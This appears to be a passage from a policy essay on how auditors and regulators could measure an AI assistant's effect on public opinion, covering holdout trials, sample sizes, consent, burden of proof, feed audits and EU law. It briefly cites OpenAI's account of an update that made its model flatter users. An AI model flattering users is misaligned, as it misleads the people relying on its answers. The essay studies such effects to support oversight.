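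Outside researchers can pay individuals to stop using AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to abstain for two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Because participants could not switch to the obvious substitutes, the trial measured the effect of quitting assistants in general. To measure what one product contributes relative to its rivals, an auditor would block only that product.

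The longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Zhao and colleagues did not measure political opinions, but they found that people who gave up AI met more people in person, and some asked friends and colleagues the questions they would have put to a chatbot. In a trial that did measure political opinions, a shift in views on a carbon tax could therefore come from the missing chatbot or from the extra conversations. The estimated effect of the assistant's absence should include both.

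Two weeks after the break, participants assigned the longer break reported using AI less than the control group did, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. If withdrawal leaves lasting habits, an auditor cannot reduce the number of participants needed by swapping the groups halfway through.

Randomised encouragement can estimate an assistant's effect without taking the assistant away from anyone. Suppose a company offers free premium access to a random half of adults, which raises use from 30% to 40%, and average support for the tax is 0.3 points higher in that half. If the offer changes opinion only by changing use, drives nobody away from the product, and people don't influence one another, the average effect on each additional user is 0.3 ÷ 0.10 = 3 points. This estimate covers only the tenth of people who used the assistant because of the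 offer, and excludes devoted users, whose opinions may have changed most. If the company made the offer to entire regions, it would also capture influence between neighbours, but it would measure only the effect of raising use from 30% to 40% and would have to extrapolate to estimate what would happen if nobody used the assistant.

Delayed access is the easiest holdout to defend, since everybody eventually gets the product. But the comparison group disappears when the delay ends, so a three-month delay can measure only the effect of three months of access. If an assistant affects opinions slowly, by changing which newspapers people read or which arguments they remember, most of the effect comes after the last clean comparison. Assigning the delay by person gives an estimate close to the local effect, while assigning it by region gives one closer to the population effect over the same three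 months.

### Random assignment of versions

Randomly assigning users to versions burdens them least and requires the fewest changes to what companies already do. Outsiders can do this in limited ways. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, while others watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. They also randomised the instructions, telling some of the chatbots simply to persuade and others to persuade with information. CITP switched ChatGPT's memory on and off inside people's own accounts. But only the company can keep millions of people on different versions for months of ordinary use.

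Some changes to an assistant may shift opinion only in combination. In its account of its sycophantic update, OpenAI reported that it had made several changes that each looked beneficial in isolation but may together have made the model flatter users. An auditor who tested a new memory feature and a new training signal one at a time could likewise find that neither moved opinion, and miss an effect that required both. Randomising the changes independently, so that some users get neither, some get one and some get both, would reveal the combined effect.

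A company could also include a version that declines to discuss the carbon tax. Comparing that version with the ordinary one would come closer to measuring the effect of the assistant's absence, at least on that subject, because users who wanted an answer would have to find it elsewhere. The estimate would still miss slant that reaches users through conversations about work or home heating.

Felton notes that when a product has had many versions, a trial's result is an average of each version's effect, weighted according to how many people used that version. An estimate from a month when most users had one model therefore does not apply to a year when they had six.

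### How many regions a holdout needs

Identification shows what an unlimited amount of data could reveal. A real holdout has a limited number of regions, and the number it needs follows from a standard formula:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of regions in each arm, δ is the effect the auditor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the regions' results without any intervention. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ.

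Detecting a 1-point effect when regions vary by 2 points takes 2 × 7.85 × 4 ÷ 1, or about 63 regions per arm and 126 in total. The United States has only 50 states, and with 25 in each arm, the smallest effect detectable with the same power is about 1.6 points. Italy has 20 regions, and with ten in each arm, the smallest detectable effect is 2.5 points.

| Situation | Regions per arm to detect 1 point |
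|---|---|
| Regions vary by 2 points | 63 |
| Regions vary by 1 point, after adjusting for earlier opinion | 16 |
| Regions vary by 2 points, and a poll of 1,000 people measures each one before and after | 142 |
| Regions vary by 2 points, and cross-border influence hides three eighths of the effect | 161 |

The third row includes polling error, because an auditor has to learn each region's opinion from polls. Two polls of 1,000 people in each region add enough sampling error to raise the effective variation between regions from 2 points to 3, so the trial would need 284 regions and 568,000 interviews. The fourth row applies the proportion from the earlier community-trial example, where outside influence shrank a 4-point gap to 2.5. Dividing the country into smaller regions provides more of them but increases the leakage, because residents have more friends across the boundary.

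Trials that assign individuals don't have this shortage. If people's opinions have a standard deviation of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, the same formula gives about 14,100 people per arm to detect a 1-point difference between two versions, and 1.4 million per arm to detect a 0.1-point difference. A popular assistant has enough users for either. However, this precision applies only to the local difference between versions, not to the population effect.

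If people are assigned individually, the auditor would have to estimate the population effect from the few whose contacts all landed in the same arm. For a million people in a randomly connected network, Basse and Airoldi's results imply that the expected variance of such an estimate is small if people have fewer than one contact on average, and enormous if they have a thousand or more. A person has far fewer than a thousand close friends but may see posts from a thousand people or more.

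### Consent

A company that altered its assistant to test how far the assistant could sway voters would come close to doing what a constraint on such influence is meant to prevent. Facebook ran a comparable experiment in 2012, when it changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread between them. After Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), the journal printed an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of an opt-out.

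Asking for consent is straightforward in a trial like that of Zhao and colleagues, whose participants knew what they were giving up. But the people who agree to give up AI for $40 a week may depend on it less than other users do. Telling them that the study is about political influence could also change the result, since people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. Researchers commonly deal with this by describing the study in general terms when they ask for consent and explaining its exact purpose afterwards.

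A regional holdout is harder to justify by consent. No company could get every resident's agreement, and because people influence one another, a trial affects some who have never used the product. An elected regional government could approve the trial on residents' behalf, with individual consent from those who answer the surveys. Some people would still lose a tool they use for work or medical questions. Withholding only political answers would reduce that loss, but the trial would then measure a narrower effect.

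The objection to version trials is weaker. Companies already give different models to different users to compare how much people like them, and each model may influence opinion whether or not anyone measures it. Comparing two versions that the company would be willing to release doesn't expose users to any influence they wouldn't otherwise risk. The objection would be stronger if the company built a deliberately slanted version and assigned it to voters before an election.

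### What AI companies have published

No AI company appears to have published a randomised holdout, or a comparison of deployed versions, that measured public opinion in 2025 or 2026. The nearest example involving a company concerned wellbeing. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran two parallel studies of emotional engagement with ChatGPT, including a randomised trial, and found that the effects varied with people's personal circumstances and how they chose to use the model. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on withdrawal came from academics at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon.

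OpenAI's description of its A/B tests lists three kinds of evidence: thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. None of these would show a change in a user's view of, say, a carbon tax, and a persuaded user might well give the answer a thumbs up. Adding a short, optional opinion survey for users in each arm would turn an existing test into the kind of version comparison described above. The survey would need about 14,100 respondents per arm to detect a 1-point difference, and similar response rates in both arms to keep the comparison fair.

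## How a constraint can be written when the baseline is uncertain

An auditor cannot test a rule that an assistant "must not distort public opinion". The rule does not say what undistorted opinion would be, whose opinion counts or how much change is too much. For the carbon tax, a checkable version might read:

*Two years after the launch, the percentage of Home's adult residents who support the carbon tax must be within 2 points of what it would have been if the assistant had never launched and its users had turned to whatever else was available.*

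This version names six things, which together fix every symbol in the formula D(P₁, P₀) ≤ ε.

| Element | In the rewritten rule | What a company could do if the rule omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All adults living in Home | Count only its users, or only non-users |
| Issue | The carbon tax | Report whichever issue had moved least |
| Measure | The percentage in favour | Report the average when the spread had changed |
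| Period | Launch to second anniversary | Pick a month when the effect had faded |
| Baseline | Replacement | Pick the baseline with the smallest effect |
| Tolerance | 2 points in either direction | Call any effect small |

The replacement baseline suits a rule about one company, but five identical assistants would each pass it. To cover them, a regulator would also need to limit their combined effect relative to the no-technology baseline.

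If a constraint names a single issue, such as a carbon tax, the company could make its assistant careful about that issue and nothing else. A regulator could instead publish a long list of issues, survey opinion on all of them before the launch and draw 20 at random for the audit. But if each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the tests are independent, a harmless assistant has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Keeping the overall risk near 5% means allowing only 0.25% per issue, which takes more data.

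The tolerance is a policy choice that can't be settled by statistics alone. A 2-point rise can turn a 49% minority into a 51% majority, so a legislature might want a smaller tolerance for a question about to go to a referendum than for one that nobody is voting on.

### Three verdicts

Suppose support stands at 56% after two years, and the auditor's data and assumptions place the baseline between 52.9% and 55.5%. The assistant's effect is then between 0.5 and 3.1 percentage points. If the limit is 2 points, the assistant may have complied or may have exceeded it by up to 1.1 points.

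Allowing three verdicts is more accurate than passing the assistant on the basis of the midpoint, 1.8, because nothing in the data makes the midpoint more likely than any other value in the range. The constraint is satisfied if the whole range lies between −2 and +2, violated if the whole range lies above +2 or below −2, and undetermined otherwise.

| Estimated effect, in points | Verdict | If the regulator must prove a violation | If the company must prove compliance |
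|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.6 | Satisfied | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5 to 3.1 | Undetermined | Pass | Fail |
| −2.6 to 1.2 | Undetermined | Pass | Fail |
| 2.3 to 3.1 | Violated | Fail | Fail |

The range should include both sampling error and doubt about the assumptions. If sampling error accounts for 0.4 points at each end, unlimited polling would narrow the range only from 0.5–3.1 points to 0.9–2.7, and the verdict would still be undetermined. A regional holdout could settle the verdict if, for example, it showed that the baseline was at least 54.2%, because the effect would then be at most 1.8 points and the assistant would pass.

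The legislature has to choose the baseline before the auditor estimates it, and the range should not include disagreement about that choice. In the earlier table of six baselines, the apparent effect ran from −4 to +6 points, but those figures measure different effects. Combining them into one range would make nearly every verdict undetermined.

### Who bears the burden of proof

For the range of 0.5 to 3.1, both the result and the company's incentive to find out more depend entirely on who has to prove what.

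Suppose the company privately thinks there is a 70% chance that its true effect is under 2 points. If the regulator must prove a violation, the company already passes. A good study would have a 70% chance of leaving that result unchanged and a 30% chance of exposing a violation, so the company does best not to measure its effect. It might also refuse to let outsiders run experiments, since a wide range of plausible effects protects it.

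If the company must prove compliance, it fails by default without a study, and running the same study gives it a 70% chance of passing. This gives the company a reason to measure, but also a reason to publish selectively. When the true effect is exactly at the limit, a 95% interval will fall entirely below the limit in 2.5% of studies. A company that ran five studies and published only the best would have about a 12% chance of passing. The regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to register every study in advance.

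The more serious objection to putting the burden of proof on companies is that harmless products would fail for lack of evidence. A new company has no data about its effect before it launches. Even an established company may struggle to prove compliance if its effect is close to the limit. In a regional holdout where regions vary by 2 points, a company with a true effect of 1 point needs about 63 regions per arm for an 80% chance of showing that it is under the limit, and a company with a true effect of 1.5 points needs about 251.

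A regulator could avoid both extremes by attaching a separate consequence to an undetermined verdict. The company could keep its product on the market but would have to run an experiment that the regulator had approved. It would fail only if it refused or if the result showed a violation. The company would then no longer benefit from ignorance about its product's effects, and a product would not be banned just because nobody had studied it. The experiment might still not settle the question, because a country with 20 regions may be too small for any experiment to narrow the range enough.

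### Limiting the difference between versions

A company would probably prefer a limit on the difference between two versions of its assistant, which it can test by assigning versions to individual users. Such a limit is easier to check than one on the total effect, but it does not cover a slant that both versions share.

The two kinds of limit work better together. A regulator could require one holdout to measure the total effect of a reference version, which the company then keeps unchanged for comparison. Each later version has to stay close to the reference, and the total effect obeys

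size of new version's effect ≤ size of reference version's effect + size of difference between them

Suppose the holdout shows that the reference version moved opinion by at most 1.2 points, and a version test shows that the new version's effect differs from the reference's by at most 0.5 points. The new version's effect is then at most 1.7 points, so the new version passes. Comparing every release with the same reference also stops small monthly changes from adding up unnoticed.

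The calculation fails if the two measurements are of different kinds. A test that assigns individuals measures a local effect, which in the earlier worked example was half the population effect. At that ratio, a local difference of 0.5 points would be a population difference of 1 point, so the total could reach 2.2 and the verdict would be undetermined. The reference measurement also goes out of date as the public, news and rival products change.

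### Cen and Shah's reference feed

Researchers at MIT have proposed a way to test a platform without measuring anyone's opinion. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, considered rules that require an algorithm to behave similarly for two different inputs, such as two users who differ only in their politics. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, applied the idea to a baseline feed, meaning the posts a user has agreed to see by following certain accounts. The audit has four steps:

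1. The auditor invents a user, so the test needs no personal data.
2. The platform produces two feeds for that user, its usual one and a baseline feed. The baseline could be chronological, or a random draw from the accounts the user follows.
3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds and fits a statistical model to each, for example one that describes the average slant of the posts.
4. If the fitted models differ by more than a threshold, the platform fails. The auditor repeats the test for other invented users, and one failure is enough.

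The auditor needs to see only the algorithm's output, so the company can keep the algorithm's workings secret. The threshold is meant to reflect whether the two feeds would lead someone to different decisions. Cen and Shah show that, under certain assumptions, the test covers what they call the "most gullible user", a hypothetical person whose decisions depend on the feed more than any real user's would.

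If the model has only one unknown, the average slant μ, the platform fails at a 5% false-alarm rate when

(μ₁ − μ₂)² ÷ σ² > (2 ÷ m) × 3.84

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average slants of the two feeds, σ is the spread of slant among posts and m is the number of posts in each feed. With 50 posts and a spread of 10 on a 100-point scale, the averages can differ by 3.9 points before the platform fails.

This test puts the burden of proof on the auditor, since the platform passes unless the feeds are clearly different. Cen and Shah chose this deliberately, so that regulators would not spend money pursuing false alarms. But it is a serious drawback for a limit on collective effects. In the example, a feed with a true lean of 3 points would pass about two times in three, yet the same lean in millions of feeds could shift opinion across a country. Pooling posts from 100 invented users would lower the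 threshold to about 0.4 points.

A platform can also make the test easier to pass by varying its content more. Doubling the spread to 20 doubles the permitted gap to 7.8 points. Cen and Shah welcome this incentive because it gives users more diverse feeds, but it also lets a platform pass by adding variety without removing its slant.

A chat assistant has no list of followed accounts, so the auditor needs another reference for each question a user might ask.

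| Reference | Baseline it resembles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results for the same question | Replacement | Many results pages now include AI summaries |
| The same assistant with memory off | Version comparison | Both answers may share a slant |
| An unchanged earlier release | Version comparison | It may share the slant, and its facts go out of date |
| A briefing written by a balanced panel | Neutral policy | Someone has to choose the panel |
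| Passages from news sources the user has picked | None of the six exactly | Most users have not picked any |

News sources picked by the user are closest to the original idea, which is based on consent. Cen and colleagues designed that idea partly for the United States, where they expect courts to reject fixed standards of acceptable content on free-speech grounds. They accept that a user who follows conspiracy theorists will have conspiracy theories in the baseline. Search results are the better choice for the rewritten carbon-tax rule, because that rule depends on what users would have turned to instead.

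Conversations also break the test's assumption that a feed's items are independent draws from one distribution, because an assistant's second answer depends on how the user responded to the first. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) extends the approach to feeds over a period of time, which is closer to what a chatbot audit would need. A company could run such an audit cheaply on every release to look for a lean in the answers. But the audit still compares only texts, so an auditor would need experiments with people to convert a lean into points of public opinion.

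### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest existing law to a duty of this kind. Its Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The companies must also reduce the risks they find and pay for independent audits.

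The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to become subject to the additional duties that come with designation (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so these duties do not yet apply in early December 2026.

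It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the product's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, but that many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which Article 34 would also cover. If the Commission disagreed, a conversation about the carbon tax might fall under the duty only when ChatGPT used search.

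The EU's AI Act covers the models underlying AI assistants and requires providers of the most powerful ones to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, the chapter on general-purpose models entered into force in August 2025 and applies from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has since discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

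Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each company proposes its own tolerance by describing and justifying its criteria for acceptable risk. The code also endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which leans towards making companies prove safety. It already gives weight to comparisons between models, since companies need not publish certain summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If companies applied that comparison to political influence, it would miss any influence that both models share, as version comparisons usually do.

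None of these duties specifies a counterfactual baseline for public opinion. Article 34 refers to "negative effects" without defining the situation to compare with, and it sets no measure or tolerance. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks also leaves these undefined, and the code's provisions on risk frameworks and risk identification leave such choices to the company.

### Access to data under Article 40

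Article 40 of the DSA could supply some of the missing evidence. It lets the Commission and national regulators demand the data they need to check compliance (Prighter). It also lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, under detailed Commission rules that provide a central portal and procedural safeguards, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

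Researchers without vetted status have a right only to the service's publicly accessible data. That is useful for a social network, where posts are public, but most chatbot conversations are private.

Vetted access would help an auditor more. A request could plausibly cover records of when OpenAI changed its models, how many people used each version and what its past A/B tests found. But researchers can request only data that already exist. If OpenAI has never asked the users in its tests about their opinions, there are no opinion data from those tests to request, and Article 40 does not oblige the company to run a holdout.

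### Whether existing law is enough

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law leaves a severe gap. They doubt that biased outputs would count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections, but a general writing tool is not intended to do so. They also think judges might not apply Article 34 of the Digital Services Act until further research shows that biased outputs harm civic discourse. On this reading, applying the law depends on a causal finding that nobody can make without a baseline.

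The DSA's record so far gives some support to this pessimism. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections in the risk reports that platforms published in November 2025. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* drew a "sobering picture" from elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, and noted that the system relies on platforms to assess themselves.

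Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic about the law's reach. The designation shows that the DSA can cover products that did not exist when legislators wrote it. Even if the chat function is not covered, they argue, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, with particular attention to elections and public debate. A defender of existing law could add that Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so a regulator with persuasion trials and evidence of a consistent lean could call an effect foreseeable without first proving that it had happened.

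That last argument is a good answer to the demand for a proven causal link, and it probably lets the DSA require OpenAI to investigate. But the DSA is still not a collective-effect constraint, because a company can assess a risk thoroughly even if no one has said how much opinion change is too much.

Filling the gap may not require a new statute. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), issued under Article 35 of the DSA, advise companies on reducing risks to elections. CERRE's *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024), a think-tank report, proposed benchmarks for judging how well platforms manage those risks. Further guidelines for chat assistants could recommend a baseline, a survey measure and a time period, and recommend that companies report a range instead of a single estimate. A binding limit of 2 points, with penalties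 for exceeding it, would probably need legislation.
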